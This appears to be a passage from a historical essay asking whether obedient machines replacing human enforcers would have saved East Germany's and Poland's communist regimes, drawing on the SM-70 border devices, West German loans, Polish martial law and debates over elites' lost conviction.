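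East Germany denied that the devices existed until Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in the West, crept up to the fence in the spring of 1976 and took down two of them. The magazine *Der Spiegel* published the evidence. When he went back for a third, a Stasi unit was waiting and shot him dead.

In October 1983 Honecker told Austrian journalists that East Germany would remove the devices, and the troops took down the last of them in November 1984. No guard had refused to maintain them, and they still worked. Many people at the time suspected that West Germany had paid for the decision.

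#### Did the loans buy the removal?

East Germany came close to default in 1981 and 1982. Banks had grown wary of lending to the whole region after Poland fell behind on its payments, and East Germany could not easily replace the loans that came due. In June 1983 Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, arranged a loan of one billion marks from West German banks, which Bonn guaranteed. A second loan of 950 million followed in July 1984. East Germany offered its future road fees as security, which Schürer and his colleagues would suggest doing again in 1989.

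The loans covered only a small part of the debt. They helped much more by convincing other banks that West Germany would not let East Germany go bankrupt, so those banks began lending again. Volze agrees that the loans helped to end the crisis, along with trade between the two Germanies and other payments from Bonn. Over the years, Bonn's political payments equalled between 12 and 50 per cent of what East Germany earned from hard-currency exports. They included ransoms for political prisoners, so repression earned the state some foreign currency.

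The dates suggest a bargain. Honecker announced the removal about three months after the first loan, and the work was finished a few months after the second. The loan agreement did not mention the devices, but Strauß later said that the East Germans had privately promised him improvements at the border. In the same period, East Germany relaxed some visitor rules and let tens of thousands of people emigrate.

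Honecker had other reasons to remove the SM-70s. East Germany had ratified a United Nations convention restricting mines and booby traps, which came into force in December 1983. The devices had embarrassed the country since Gartenschläger's theft. They were also becoming less necessary, because the border troops were building a better alarm fence further back to catch people before they reached the frontier. A government that had depended entirely on the SM-70 would probably have demanded much more in return for removing it.

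The loans therefore probably determined when the devices were removed, and made it much harder to keep them. They are less likely to have been the only reason. The other motives were also connected with the West, since East Germany's reputation there affected both its trade and its credit. Honecker's government gave up weapons that did not depend on a guard's willingness to shoot, partly to please its creditors. The same concern for its reputation in the West led it to suspend shooting at the border in April 1989.

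The SM-70 also made it easier to hold leaders responsible. In 1993 a Berlin court convicted three members of the National Defence Council, including Streletz, over deaths at the border, several of which the devices had caused. Because no guard had fired in those cases, the judges looked to the men who had authorised the weapon.

### What machines would have saved

Automated enforcement would have reduced some of the cost of staying in power. East Germany's army, border troops, police and Stasi employed about 400,000 people, or 4 to 5 per cent of all workers. Stasi officers earned more than most people and had their own clinics and holiday homes. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to buy loyalty this way.

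Suppose machines had replaced all these people at no cost, and each had gone into a factory and produced as much as the average worker. National income was about 275 billion East German marks, so this would have added about 12 billion a year. Schürer and his colleagues estimated that stopping the growth of the debt in 1990 would take 30 billion. Even on these very generous assumptions, the extra output would have covered only two fifths of that. On the Bundesbank's lower estimate of the debt, 12 billion might have been enough.

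The effect on the debt would depend a good deal on when the machines arrived. In 1989, East Germany had to spend about 4.3 of its own marks to earn one West German mark. At that rate, exporting all of the extra output could have earned about 2.8 billion West German marks a year, or about 25 billion between 1980 and 1989, which is more than the Bundesbank's figure for the entire debt. Western customers probably would not have bought so much from factories that already struggled to sell to them, but even a third of that amount would have made the country noticeably more solvent.

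Machines introduced in the autumn of 1989 would not have produced any of these savings in time. Any spare parts from the West would also have cost hard currency, as Hungary's alarm wire did.

#### After a massacre

The East German government's strongest option might have been to use force and stop paying its debts. The draft plan for 1990 showed exports to the West slightly larger than imports, so without debt payments the country could, on paper, have kept importing about as much as before. Poland had been behind on its payments since 1981, and its communist government had lasted another eight years. Default combined with automated enforcement might have produced the poor, indebted but surviving East Germany that Garton Ash imagined.

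If East Germany had defaulted, its imports would probably have fallen sharply. Suppliers normally let buyers pay after some months, but they ask a defaulter for cash. Creditors could also have seized East German ships and bank accounts abroad. Two poor harvests had forced the country to resume importing Western grain, and it could not easily have postponed those purchases.

Bankers do not necessarily stop lending to a government that has killed people, but they had lent to East Germany largely because they expected Bonn to back its debts. After a massacre in Leipzig, no West German chancellor could easily have guaranteed another loan. Bonn would also have been under pressure to stop paying East Germany for the release of prisoners and the use of transit roads. Western governments froze new loans to China after the killings in Beijing in June 1989 and resumed most of them within about two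 years, but East Germany, unlike China, was not a large and growing market.

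## Poland's martial law of 1981 and its aftermath

East Germany never tried to combine force with debt default, but Poland had done roughly that since 1981. In December of that year, its government sent soldiers and police against Solidarity, a trade union with about ten million members in a country of 36 million. The soldiers and police obeyed almost completely, giving General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who headed the party, the government and the army, nearly everything that obedient machines would have. Martial law in Poland is therefore the nearest thing to a real test of what dependable enforcers could do for a communist regime.

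### From price rises to Solidarity

Polish workers had repeatedly stopped the government from raising food prices. In December 1970 an increase led to strikes on the Baltic coast. Soldiers and police killed more than 40 people, and the party replaced its leader. In June 1976 the government cancelled another increase a day after announcing it.

In July 1980, under pressure from the Western banks that had lent it money, the government raised the price of some meat, and strikes spread across the country. Workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk joined them in August after managers dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator active in an illegal union. At the end of the month the government signed agreements that allowed unions independent of the party. *Fugitive Leverage* (Bartel, 2016) studies the crisis that followed as part of the history of international finance, which Bartel thinks historians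 had neglected.

Solidarity's main weapon was the strike. In March 1981, after police beat several of its activists in Bydgoszcz, most of the country's workers stopped work for four hours.

### The operation of 13 December

The party leadership regarded the agreements as a temporary concession. It had considered martial law in August 1980 but rejected it as impossible to carry out, according to *The IPN on the 25th anniversary of introducing of the Martial Law* (2006), an account by the Institute of National Remembrance, the Polish state body that investigates communist-era crimes. The interior ministry and the army's general staff began planning for it in October and tested the plans in a joint exercise in February 1981. The leadership held back from imposing martial law because it feared how people would react.

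The regime then tried to shift public opinion. The interior ministry's plans included keeping tension high, since further strikes could serve as a pretext for martial law. Between September and late November, support for Solidarity in opinion polls fell from 74 to 58 per cent, and confidence in the government rose from 30 to 51 per cent. The army also kept outgoing conscripts for two extra months so that it did not have to rely on recruits who had just lived through a year of Solidarity.

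Late on 12 December, police and soldiers occupied the radio and television buildings and cut the telephone lines, including those of ambulances and fire brigades. The Council of State approved the legal basis for martial law only after midnight, when the arrests had begun. Police detained more than 3,000 people that night, among them nearly all of Solidarity's national leadership. They eventually interned 9,736 people.

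The historian Tomasz Kozłowski counts 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 members of the militia (the Polish police) and secret police in the operation. Most of the soldiers were conscripts with no wish to confront anyone. One later recalled trying not to look at people and pretending that he came from another town. The army mostly patrolled and displayed its tanks, and left beatings and arrests to the militia and secret police. The government thus gave the least demanding tasks to the soldiers, who were the most likely to refuse orders.

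Workers barricaded themselves inside mines, shipyards and steelworks. Tanks broke down the gates or walls, usually at night, and then the ZOMO, the riot police, went in with truncheons and gas. Miners at the Wujek coal mine in Katowice went on strike after militiamen broke into the flat of the mine's Solidarity chairman, Jan Ludwiczak, and took him away, according to the Silesian Centre for Freedom and Solidarity's *The Nine from Wujek*. On 16 December a special ZOMO unit opened fire at the mine. Six miners died that day and three more died later from their wounds, according to Przystanek Historia's *The world is watching*.

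Kozłowski writes that the killings intimidated workers in many other plants. The last strikers, 1,200 miners underground at the Piast mine, came up on 28 December. Estimates of the death toll under martial law range from several dozen to more than a hundred, according to TVN24's *43 years ago, tanks rolled out onto the streets*.

A few enforcers refused. Some militia officers deserted to the West, some judges would not pass sentence in political cases, and a few dozen prosecutors would not take part in summary trials. The Institute of National Remembrance reports that 19 interior ministry officers killed themselves in the first half of 1982, compared with 14 in the whole of 1981. None of this slowed the operation. The government put soldiers in charge of major workplaces, where workers faced severe penalties even for staying at home. Employers had dismissed over 55,000 people by August 1982.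 A court sentenced a train driver to two years in prison for sounding his whistle for a minute in protest.

The planners of martial law had considered a much worse case, with a general strike, crowds attacking party buildings and a possible need for Warsaw Pact troops, but it did not happen. Automated enforcement could hardly have imposed martial law more quickly, though it might have been able to do so a year earlier.

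### Did Jaruzelski ask for Soviet troops?

Jaruzelski always defended martial law as the lesser of two evils, saying that the Soviet army would otherwise have invaded. He had reason to fear an invasion. Soviet divisions stood ready around Poland's borders, and Soviet officers told the Poles that invasion plans existed. Baltic Worlds' *The CPSU Politburo and the Polish Crisis 1980—1981* (2011) reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his colleagues in October 1980 that they could not lose Poland.

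By the end of 1981 the Soviet leaders had privately decided not to send troops to Poland. According to the working notes of their meeting on 10 December, translated in the Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said that even if Solidarity took control of Poland, "that's the way it will be". He was worried about Western economic sanctions and said that the Soviet Union had to look after itself first. Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, said that sending troops would be a catastrophe. Gromyko wanted the ambassador in Warsaw to dispel Jaruzelski's idea that Soviet troops might come.

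The same notes show that the Soviet leaders thought Jaruzelski wanted military help. One of them reported that the Poles hoped for foreign troops if their own forces could not cope with Solidarity. Andropov complained that Jaruzelski was also making martial law depend on economic aid.

More evidence emerged in November 1997 at a conference of former Polish, Soviet and American officials near Warsaw. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who had commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, brought his former adjutant, Viktor Anoshkin, who had kept a notebook during the crisis. According to Byrne's *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982*, other participants pressed Anoshkin until he let them copy several pages.

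In the entry for 11 December, published by the National Security Archive, the Polish side asked whether it could count on Soviet military assistance and was told, "No troops will be sent." That day General Florian Siwicki, Jaruzelski's closest aide, told Kulikov that Poland could not impose martial law without Soviet support, and that Jaruzelski might delay it by a day. Kulikov replied that the Poles had enough strength and should act.

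Kramer, who translated the notebook, concludes that Jaruzelski was "desperately promoting" the intervention he later claimed to have prevented. Kramer points out that Gorbachev, who admired Jaruzelski, and a former KGB chief in Warsaw both remembered Suslov turning down a Polish request. Jaruzelski denied asking for troops. During a break at the conference, he confronted Kulikov in front of witnesses, saying, "You know what you said to me then."

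The case against Jaruzelski is strong but incomplete. The notebook records the words "This is terrible news for us!!" without naming the speaker, and the attribution to Jaruzelski is Kramer's. At the Soviet meeting of 10 December, Suslov and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said that the Poles opposed the introduction of troops. Jaruzelski may also have believed that he had been promised Soviet help. In April 1981 Kulikov had told East German officers that a Polish request for help would be a different matter if the Poles had first tried alone and failed, and he may have given Jaruzelski the same impression. Jaruzelski could have feared an uninvited invasion for most of the crisis and still wanted Soviet troops in reserve at the end.

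Either way, Jaruzelski doubted that his own forces would be enough. In the earlier model, a leader who saw no value in stepping down needed an 80 per cent chance of obedience before he would act. Soviet troops in reserve would have removed most of the penalty for failure. With no penalty at all, a 40 per cent chance would have been enough. Obedient machines would have given Jaruzelski the same reassurance without Moscow's help, but he imposed martial law without either Soviet troops in reserve or machines.

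### Prices, wages and coal

Martial law let the government raise food prices, which strikers had prevented in 1970, 1976 and 1980. In February 1982 it raised them by up to 250 per cent, far more than in any of those years, and no large strikes followed. Official figures for the rest of the decade show that people lost a great deal and recovered slowly.

| Year | Change in national output | Rise in consumer prices | Real wages (1981 = 100) |
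|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | −12 per cent | 21 per cent | 100 |
| 1982 | −5.5 per cent | 101 per cent | 75 |
| 1983 | +6 per cent | 22 per cent | 76 |
| 1984 | +6 per cent | 15 per cent | 76 |
| 1985 | +3 per cent | 15 per cent | 79 |
| 1986 | +5 per cent | 18 per cent | 81 |
| 1987 | +2 per cent | 25 per cent | 79 |
| 1988 | +5 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 |

Real wages fell by a quarter in one year. In 1989, planners in East Berlin thought a cut of about this size would make their country ungovernable, but Poland's government imposed one and survived. This supports the idea that a regime with reliable enforcers can impose losses without consent. Official price figures probably understate the loss, because many goods were available only after hours of queuing or on the black market.

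Poland's output fell by roughly a quarter between 1978 and 1982 and recovered slowly. In 1988 it was still no higher than in 1978. Strikes cannot explain the slow recovery, because after 1981 there were hardly any until 1988.

Coal, Poland's main source of hard currency, shows what military discipline could achieve. The mines produced 201 million tonnes in 1979 and 163 million in 1981, a year of strikes and newly won free Saturdays. Under martial law miners worked many of those Saturdays again, and output rose 16 per cent to 189 million tonnes in 1982. A sixth weekly shift would by itself add 20 per cent, so longer hours could account for the whole increase. Output then stayed just above 190 million tonnes a year until 1988 and fell in 1989.

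A soldier at the pithead can count the men who go down and the wagons that come up, but he can't see whether a miner looks after his equipment, and he can't supply a missing Western part. Supervision works even less well in a machine-tool factory, where quality depends on hundreds of small decisions that nobody watches. Polish workers also had little reason to work hard, since their pay bought a quarter less than before and the shops were often empty.

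More coal did not necessarily mean more for consumers either. Kolodko, Ostrowski and Rosati (1989), in *Stabilization Policy in Poland*, use the phrase "self-eating economy" for a system that consumes much of its output to make more output. Coal went to steelworks and power stations, and some of their steel and electricity went back to the mines.

Farmers were even harder to command. Polish peasants owned most of the farmland, and in late 1981 they were withholding produce from the state and selling it on private markets at high prices. Nikolai Baibakov, the Soviet planning chief, told Soviet leaders on 10 December that he had suggested requisitioning the produce. Machines could have seized a harvest, but farmers would have planted less if they expected to lose the next one.

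### Sanctions and debt

Gromyko expected the West to refuse Poland credit if the Polish government crushed Solidarity, and he was right. The United States stopped food credits and Polish airline flights within days of martial law. It also ended low tariffs on Polish goods in 1982 and blocked Poland's application to join the International Monetary Fund. According to Kozłowski, the Central Intelligence Agency spent about 20 million dollars helping Solidarity.

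Western governments also broke off talks on rescheduling what Poland owed them. This eased the pressure on Poland, which stopped paying those governments until talks resumed in 1985. It continued to negotiate with the banks, which postponed its repayments year after year. Unpaid interest was added to the total, and the fall of the dollar after 1985 increased the dollar value of loans in other currencies. Although Poland received few new loans, its debt rose from about 26 billion dollars in 1981 to 41 billion in 1989, or about 6 per cent a year.

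The shortage of credit mattered more than the growing debt. Factories built with Western equipment in the 1970s needed Western parts and materials. Kolodko and colleagues estimated the annual foreign exchange gap at 3.0 to 3.5 billion dollars in 1989, and noted that the government, Solidarity and international institutions all gave similar figures.

Creditor governments used Poland's need for money to demand the release of prisoners. Jaruzelski lifted martial law in July 1983, and an amnesty in September 1986 freed almost all the remaining political prisoners. Poland joined the IMF that year, and President Reagan lifted the last American sanctions in February 1987. By then the Polish government was dismantling its repression partly to borrow again.

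### The referendum and the strikes of 1988

In 1987 the government sought consent for another round of price rises. In a referendum on 29 November, it asked voters whether they supported a programme of radical economic reform that would mean two or three difficult years, and whether they wanted more democracy. Under the government's rules, each proposal needed the support of half of all eligible voters. About 67 per cent voted, and 66 per cent of those said yes to the first question, or 44 per cent of the electorate. The second did slightly better but also failed. *Referendum on Austerity* (2026), an article in the Journal of Contemporary History, links the vote to Poland's return to the IMF.

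The Polish government announced its own defeat in the 1987 referendum on its reforms, whereas East Germany's government claimed almost total support in its local elections of May 1989. Jaruzelski's ministers wanted to know whether people would put up with the reforms, and they could not have learned that from an invented result.

The government raised prices anyway in February 1988, food by about 40 per cent. In April and May, workers went on strike in Bydgoszcz, at the Nowa Huta steelworks near Kraków and in the Gdańsk shipyard. ZOMO riot police stormed Nowa Huta on 5 May and beat the strikers, and the strikes ended within days. The police had obeyed again, but in August miners in Silesia walked out, followed by dockers and shipyard workers.

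Many of the strikers were in their twenties and had been at school when Solidarity was legal. Paczkowski (2006), in *Wojna polsko-jaruzelska* ("The Polish-Jaruzelski War"), argues that martial law halted the revolution but could not remove its driving force, the tens of thousands of people who carried on in secret. This explains why the young strikers still had a union to join, but not why they went on strike. More thorough arrests would not have stopped men the police had never heard of.

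Employers settled many of the disputes by raising pay, so real wages grew by about 14 per cent in 1988 even though prices rose by 60 per cent. The government had kept the 1982 price rises in place by making protest dangerous. It lost most of the benefit of the 1988 rises because it no longer made protest dangerous enough and would not or could not hold down wages.

### The decision to bargain

In August 1988 the leadership had plans ready for a state of emergency, but on 26 August the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, went on television and offered talks instead. He met Solidarity's chairman, Lech Wałęsa, five days later. Wałęsa agreed to ask the miners and dockers to go back to work, and they did so with some reluctance.

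The government needed someone whom strikers trusted to make an agreement for them, a role Wałęsa had just filled. Machines could have broken a strike, but they could not have negotiated an end to it. *Poland* (1989), an article in the American magazine Dissent, quotes the Solidarity adviser Ryszard Bugaj, who argued that the state should accept independent unions because there was no other way to settle labour disputes.

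The talks then stalled over legalising Solidarity. Many in Poland blamed Mieczysław Rakowski, the new prime minister, who disliked the union. In January 1989 the party's Central Committee also resisted legalisation, until Jaruzelski, Kiszczak, Siwicki and Rakowski threatened to resign. The first three were the generals who had organised martial law.

Some of the Solidarity and government experts had much in common. Osiatyński's *TINA and alternative strategies for Polish economic transformation* describes a group of economists who spent five days in Stockholm and wrote 78 pages on whether Poland could copy the Swedish model. Two of them soon sat at the Round Table, one for each side.

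The Round Table ran from 6 February to 5 April. The government agreed to legalise Solidarity again and to hold early elections, in which the party and its allies would keep 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house. Voters would freely choose the rest of that house and all of a new Senate. The two houses would together elect a president, whom both sides expected to be Jaruzelski.

The party also put 35 of its most prominent figures on a national list without opponents. Each needed half the votes, and voters could cross out names. On 4 June they rejected 33 of the 35, including Rakowski and Kiszczak. The Chinese army had cleared the streets of Beijing hours before the polls opened.

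Jaruzelski still commanded the army and Kiszczak the police, but they accepted the result. In July parliament elected Jaruzelski president by a single vote. In August two small parties that had been allied with the communists for four decades joined Solidarity, giving it the majority it needed to form Mazowiecki's government. According to Kozłowski, neither general was ever held criminally responsible for imposing martial law.

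### Had force failed, or had Moscow changed?

Jaruzelski's crackdown kept the party in power for more than seven years, but Kozłowski says that it was "merely buying time". That could mean force had failed, because it broke the union but left an economy that nobody could run without the workers' cooperation. It could also mean force would have kept working, but the party gave up because Moscow no longer wanted it to fight.

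Moscow's willingness to send troops cannot be the difference between 1981 and 1988, because the Soviet leaders ruled out sending them in December 1981. They might have reconsidered if Solidarity had taken power, since their supply lines to East Germany ran through Poland. But they had refused Jaruzelski before he imposed martial law, so Soviet troops were no more available to him then than in 1988.

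In 1981 Moscow pressed Poland's leaders to use force and promised them economic help, whereas in 1988 Gorbachev encouraged talks. By then Poles were also less afraid. Władysław Frasyniuk, a Solidarity leader, recalled that in 1981 the union had feared a Soviet invasion more than its own government. That fear probably helped Jaruzelski, since many conscripts and civilians could tell themselves that Polish tanks were better than Soviet ones. Some of the obedience of 1981 therefore rested on a Soviet threat that Moscow had secretly dropped.

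The timing partly supports the economic explanation. Kiszczak offered talks three months before Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations and seven months before the Soviet leadership secretly agreed not to use force in Eastern Europe. The amnesty of 1986 and the referendum of 1987 came earlier still. This sequence fits well with Bartel's view that indebted governments shared power to get consent for austerity. Perkowski (2024), reviewing Bartel's book for a Polish journal, remarks that Polish accounts of the fall of communism leave out the oil crisis of 1973, where Bartel begins.

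Economic failure gave the party a reason to talk, but it did not determine how much the party would concede. A government in Jaruzelski's position could have offered Solidarity legal status and some seats, then declared an emergency after losing the election. Moscow would have welcomed that in 1981. In August 1989, however, Gorbachev advised Rakowski against a long confrontation, and the party gave way. Soviet policy therefore probably mattered more to the party's surrender of power than to its decision to open talks.

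Paczkowski disagrees with the lawyer and political scientist Lech Mażewski, who thinks Poland would have become independent even without Solidarity, because the Soviet Union was going to lose the Cold War anyway. Mażewski's best evidence is that countries with much weaker opposition movements had much the same outcome. But several of them acted only after Poland had shown what Moscow would accept. The historian Timothy Snyder, quoted by Tausendfreund in *Reassessing 1989*, calls the Polish events the "first and decisive act" of the revolution.

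A second martial law in 1988 would probably have found enough obedient police. It would also have brought back the sanctions that the government had spent five years trying to get lifted, and left it with the same mines, debts and shortages. Kolodko and colleagues wrote in July 1989 that a government can draw its strength from popular support or from efficient policing, and that market reform needs popular support. The price rises of 1982 show that policing could force through one harsh measure. Jaruzelski could have repeated this every few years, but the Polish record gives no reason to think that automated police would have made the economy more productive in between, unless machines had also done the strikers' work.

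## Whether party elites still believed in the system

Jaruzelski and Kiszczak crushed Solidarity in 1981 but accepted its election victory in 1989, though they still commanded the same forces. Several scholars attribute this change, in Poland and across the region, to ideological exhaustion, meaning that communist leaders no longer believed in their system strongly enough to kill for it. If they are right, automated enforcement would have been of little use in 1989, because almost nobody wanted to give the order to kill.

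### The argument from lost conviction

In *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?*, the sociologist Daniel Chirot (1990) rules out the usual causes of revolution and concludes that the remaining explanation is "utter moral rot". None of the six countries had lost a war, and the East German and Czechoslovak economies were not yet causing immediate problems. The governments also had plenty of tanks and large, loyal secret police forces.

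In his account, the trouble began with an outdated idea of an advanced economy. Lenin and Stalin grew up when steel, coal and chemicals were the most advanced industries, and Stalin built the Soviet economy around them. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had "the world's most advanced late nineteenth century economy", while the West had moved on to cars and then electronics. Communism claimed to be a science of history, so falling behind discredited the doctrine as well as the planners.

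Daily life also weakened belief in the system. People could get what they needed only by breaking the rules, which left managers and professionals open to blackmail and aware that they were living a lie. Chirot thinks peasants might have put up with this, but communism had turned many of their children into educated city-dwellers who would not. Writers and other intellectuals helped them see through the official claims. According to Chirot, this "utterly destroyed the will of those in power to resist".

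Di Palma (1991), in *Legitimation from the Top to Civil Society*, explains why communist rulers in particular needed to believe in the system. Communist parties relied on what he calls legitimation from the top, in which the rulers themselves confirm their right to rule. The parties claimed to be carrying out a universal theory of history, so they did not treat unpopularity as evidence against that right. But once the rulers could no longer defend the theory, and Moscow no longer stood behind them, they had no popular approval to fall back on.

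Paul Hollander, a sociologist who left Hungary after 1956, looked for the same loss of confidence in the lives of defectors, Soviet reformers, senior officials, East European leaders and heads of the political police in *Political will and personal belief* (Hollander, 1999). Social History Portal's *Decline and Fall of Soviet Communism*, a review of the book, quotes his view that the elite's "self-assurance and sense of legitimacy" are the key to maintaining a highly authoritarian system. The reviewer thinks the point is worth making but is not entirely convinced by Hollander's claims for it.

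### What officials had stopped believing

"Ideological exhaustion" can describe several states of mind. An official may decide that the doctrine is false, for example that planning is no fairer or more efficient than a market. He may still like the doctrine but conclude socialism is going to lose to the West. Or he may realise he could keep his house, income and position without the party. Any of these would make him less willing to order a massacre, but they have different causes and are supported by different evidence.

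#### The doctrine and its prospects

The best figures come from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig, a state body that surveyed young East Germans from the late 1960s and kept many of its results secret. The share of apprentices who said they identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism, the official doctrine, fell from a little under half in 1975 to about one in ten by 1989. The share who were sure that socialism would prevail throughout the world was still around half in 1984 but fell to about one in ten by 1988.

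Belief in the doctrine therefore declined over more than a decade, while confidence in its victory fell sharply within about four years, when Gorbachev began to speak openly about Soviet failures. The surveys also count against Chirot's claim that young people had grown up knowing that everything was a lie, since about half of apprentices still felt strongly attached to East Germany in 1985. Some of them were probably hiding their real opinions from a state institute, so part of the later fall may be due to greater candor.

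An apprentice of 17 in 1988 could be a conscript a year or two later, so the figures are better evidence about the people whom machines would have replaced than about the leaders who would have commanded the machines. Honecker himself showed no sign of doubt. In August 1989, when engineers presented him with samples of a new microprocessor, he quoted an old rhyme that neither ox nor ass could halt the advance of socialism. His colleagues voted him out two months later.

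Party resignations are harder to interpret. The East German ruling party had about 2.3 million members at the start of 1989 and about 700,000 in February 1990. When Hungary's party dissolved itself in October 1989, it asked its roughly 700,000 members to join its successor, but only about 50,000 had done so by the end of the year. Most of these people left after their party had lost its power to help their careers. Their departure suggests that many had joined to advance their careers, but it doesn't show what they believed while the party still ruled.

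Poland's party lost about a million of its three million members between 1980 and 1984, and many of those who left did so in protest. The government survived anyway because the police and the army kept obeying it.

#### Officials who no longer needed the party

In Poland and Hungary, officials were already moving into business before communist rule ended. From January 1989 a new Hungarian law made it easy to set up companies, and managers used it to move the best parts of state enterprises into firms they controlled. Polish managers set up private firms that rented equipment from the state factories they ran, or bought from them cheaply. Poles called these "nomenklatura companies", after the list of posts that only people approved by the party could fill.

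The political scientist Steven Solnick described a similar process in the Soviet Union in his book *Stealing the State* (1998). One of his cases is the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth organisation. State enterprises held credits that they could use only to pay each other, and from 1987 Komsomol officials could run commercial centres that converted these credits into cash. Their superiors did not stop them, and other officials who saw this hurried to take what they could before somebody else did.

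Solnick compared this to a bank run in which the state's own employees rushed to withdraw. Kotkin used the same image for the crowds of 1989. Solnick also studied conscription, which broke down when local officials stopped enforcing it. A state with machines would not have needed conscripts. But machines could not have stopped a factory director from leasing a workshop to his own company, because the law allowed it.

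This kind of exhaustion cannot explain all six cases. Officials in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania had very few legal ways to turn their posts into private property before the autumn of 1989. Many later did well in business, but there is little evidence that they expected this when they gave up power.

### Can anyone measure belief?

Chirot admitted that scholars "barely know how to study moral perceptions and legitimacy". He reached his conclusion by ruling out other causes, which works only if he considered them all. He also gives Gorbachev a large role, and Gorbachev's policy could have made leaders surrender even if they fully believed the doctrine. The argument also risks being circular. If the only evidence that leaders had lost their will is that they gave up, lost will does not explain why they gave up.

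The leaders' later testimony is not reliable evidence of what they believed. *One of a Dwindling Breed*, an essay on Hollander's work, points out that his book rests partly on interviews from the early 1990s. By then a former minister had good reason to say that he had long had private doubts, since this made him look more humane and cleverer. Hollander knew of this problem. In a later paper for the Cato Institute, he described public attitudes to the communist past as a mixture of "oblivion, denial, and repression", and linked them to many citizens' part in keeping the system going.

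Even an honest official might not have known what he believed. Di Palma quotes the Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who thought that officials repeated the same absurdities so often that "they began to believe or half-believe in them themselves". Their statements in party meetings are no better evidence of their beliefs, because everyone there used the party's official language.

Other governments have survived without any conviction. Chirot names Burma, Guatemala and Zaire, where corrupt rulers kept power with little more than armies they paid by letting them loot the country. Di Palma concedes in a note that some undemocratic regimes survive without virtue or support. He suggests that communist officials took the loss of their creed harder than officials in Western dictatorships did, because their identity depended more on it. Communist officials may also have had a simpler reason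 to give up power. A Polish factory director could hope to become an owner, while a colonel in Zaire who gave up power lost his income.

Ceaușescu, by contrast, held on to the Stalinist vision until his last day in power, Chirot writes, but had filled his party with relatives and flatterers who did not tell him the truth. A dictatorship could therefore survive without conviction at the top, as Zaire showed, and conviction was not enough to save one. Whether a lack of conviction was decisive depends on what else the rulers had, including an acceptable way out.

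### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan agrees that communist leaders lost faith but denies that they did so because their policies failed. In Econlib's *The Idea Trap* he points out that living standards in the communist countries had never been better than when Gorbachev's reforms began. If poor results destroyed faith, he argues, the Soviet Union would have ended seventy years earlier. He thinks the Soviet empire could have endured to this day, but its leadership "simply lost faith".

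In a blog post, Caplan (2010) blamed "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", who "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He wrote that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people, beginning with active dissidents, and stayed in office. One reader asked how a man without ruthlessness could have risen to the top of such a system. Answering a similar question in a later post on Econlib, Caplan argued that stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who after two generations vastly outnumber the true believers willing to shed blood.

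Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) turns this into a general theory. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but he thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to keep power and the rest was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants. Such regimes ended when they were defeated militarily or when successors relaxed their grip.

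Caplan argues in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that, to last, a regime must choose its future leaders carefully and protect them from doubt. But as long as freer countries exist, it must also let them learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn demoralises them. He therefore thinks anything that solved the succession problem would be very dangerous, as would a world government, because it would leave no freer country to compare with.

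According to an early version of the 80,000 Hours profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan has three kinds of technology in mind: better surveillance, ways of engineering people's behaviour, and treatments that make leaders live longer. On Bet On It, he gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. A later version of the profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

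Caplan's theory partly fits the events of 1989. Honecker was 77 when he fell and Zhivkov 78. Krenz was 52, Mladenov 53, Urbánek 48 and Hungary's Németh 41, and none of these younger men ordered a crackdown. But Willi Stoph, who proposed Honecker's dismissal, was 75. Poland had no change of generation, since the generals who had imposed martial law also legalised Solidarity.

Chirot's essay also offers an answer to Caplan's point about the seventy years. He argues that people could have tolerated almost everything else if the promised society had been on its way. In the 1930s Soviet citizens were hungry, but steel mills were going up and capitalism was in a depression. Fifty years later people ate much better but had less reason to expect that socialism would overtake the West. On this view, the direction of change destroyed people's faith, and Caplan's comparison of living standards leaves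 that out.

Automated enforcement in Eastern Europe would not have changed the most important leadership succession, the Soviet Politburo's choice of Gorbachev in March 1985.

### How many believers a regime needs

The East German regime needed enough of the 400,000 or so people in its army and security services to be willing to use force when ordered. They did not all have to be convinced communists, because pay, habit and fear also produce obedience. Automated enforcement might reduce the number of people needed to the person in command and some technicians, which would make the conviction of those few much more important.

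Suppose that some share of party members would still kill to keep the system, that leaders and enforcers are random samples of the party, and that a human force works only if at least half its members are willing. A force of 100,000 is so large that it almost certainly works if the share is clearly above half and fails if it is clearly below. Someone at the top must also be willing to give the order. The table shows the chance that a crackdown goes ahead. The last column assumes a vote in a committee of 21, about the size of East Germany's Politburo.

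| Share of the party still willing to kill | Human force, one leader decides | Machines, one leader decides | Machines, a majority of 21 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | almost 0 | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 45 per cent | almost 0 | 45 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 97 per cent |

If most of the party is still committed, automated enforcement adds nothing for a single leader, because his men would have obeyed anyway. It helps most when too few people still believe in the system for a human force to work. Even then, the regime depends on the leader being one of the minority who would still kill. If a committee controls the machines, the same loss of belief that disabled the army usually disables the committee.

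Leaders may be more willing than the average member, because parties promote people for loyalty and those at the top have more to lose. But they also know more about the economy and the West, which is Caplan's dilemma again. Hollander thought the political police were arguably the most committed officials of all, because their work demanded more ruthlessness than other jobs and high ideals were the best justification for it.

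Automated enforcement would probably have helped most with a Politburo member who half-believed in the system and might have regained his confidence if he had known that the police would obey. It could have done little to sway an official like Urbánek, who expected force to gain the regime only a few months.

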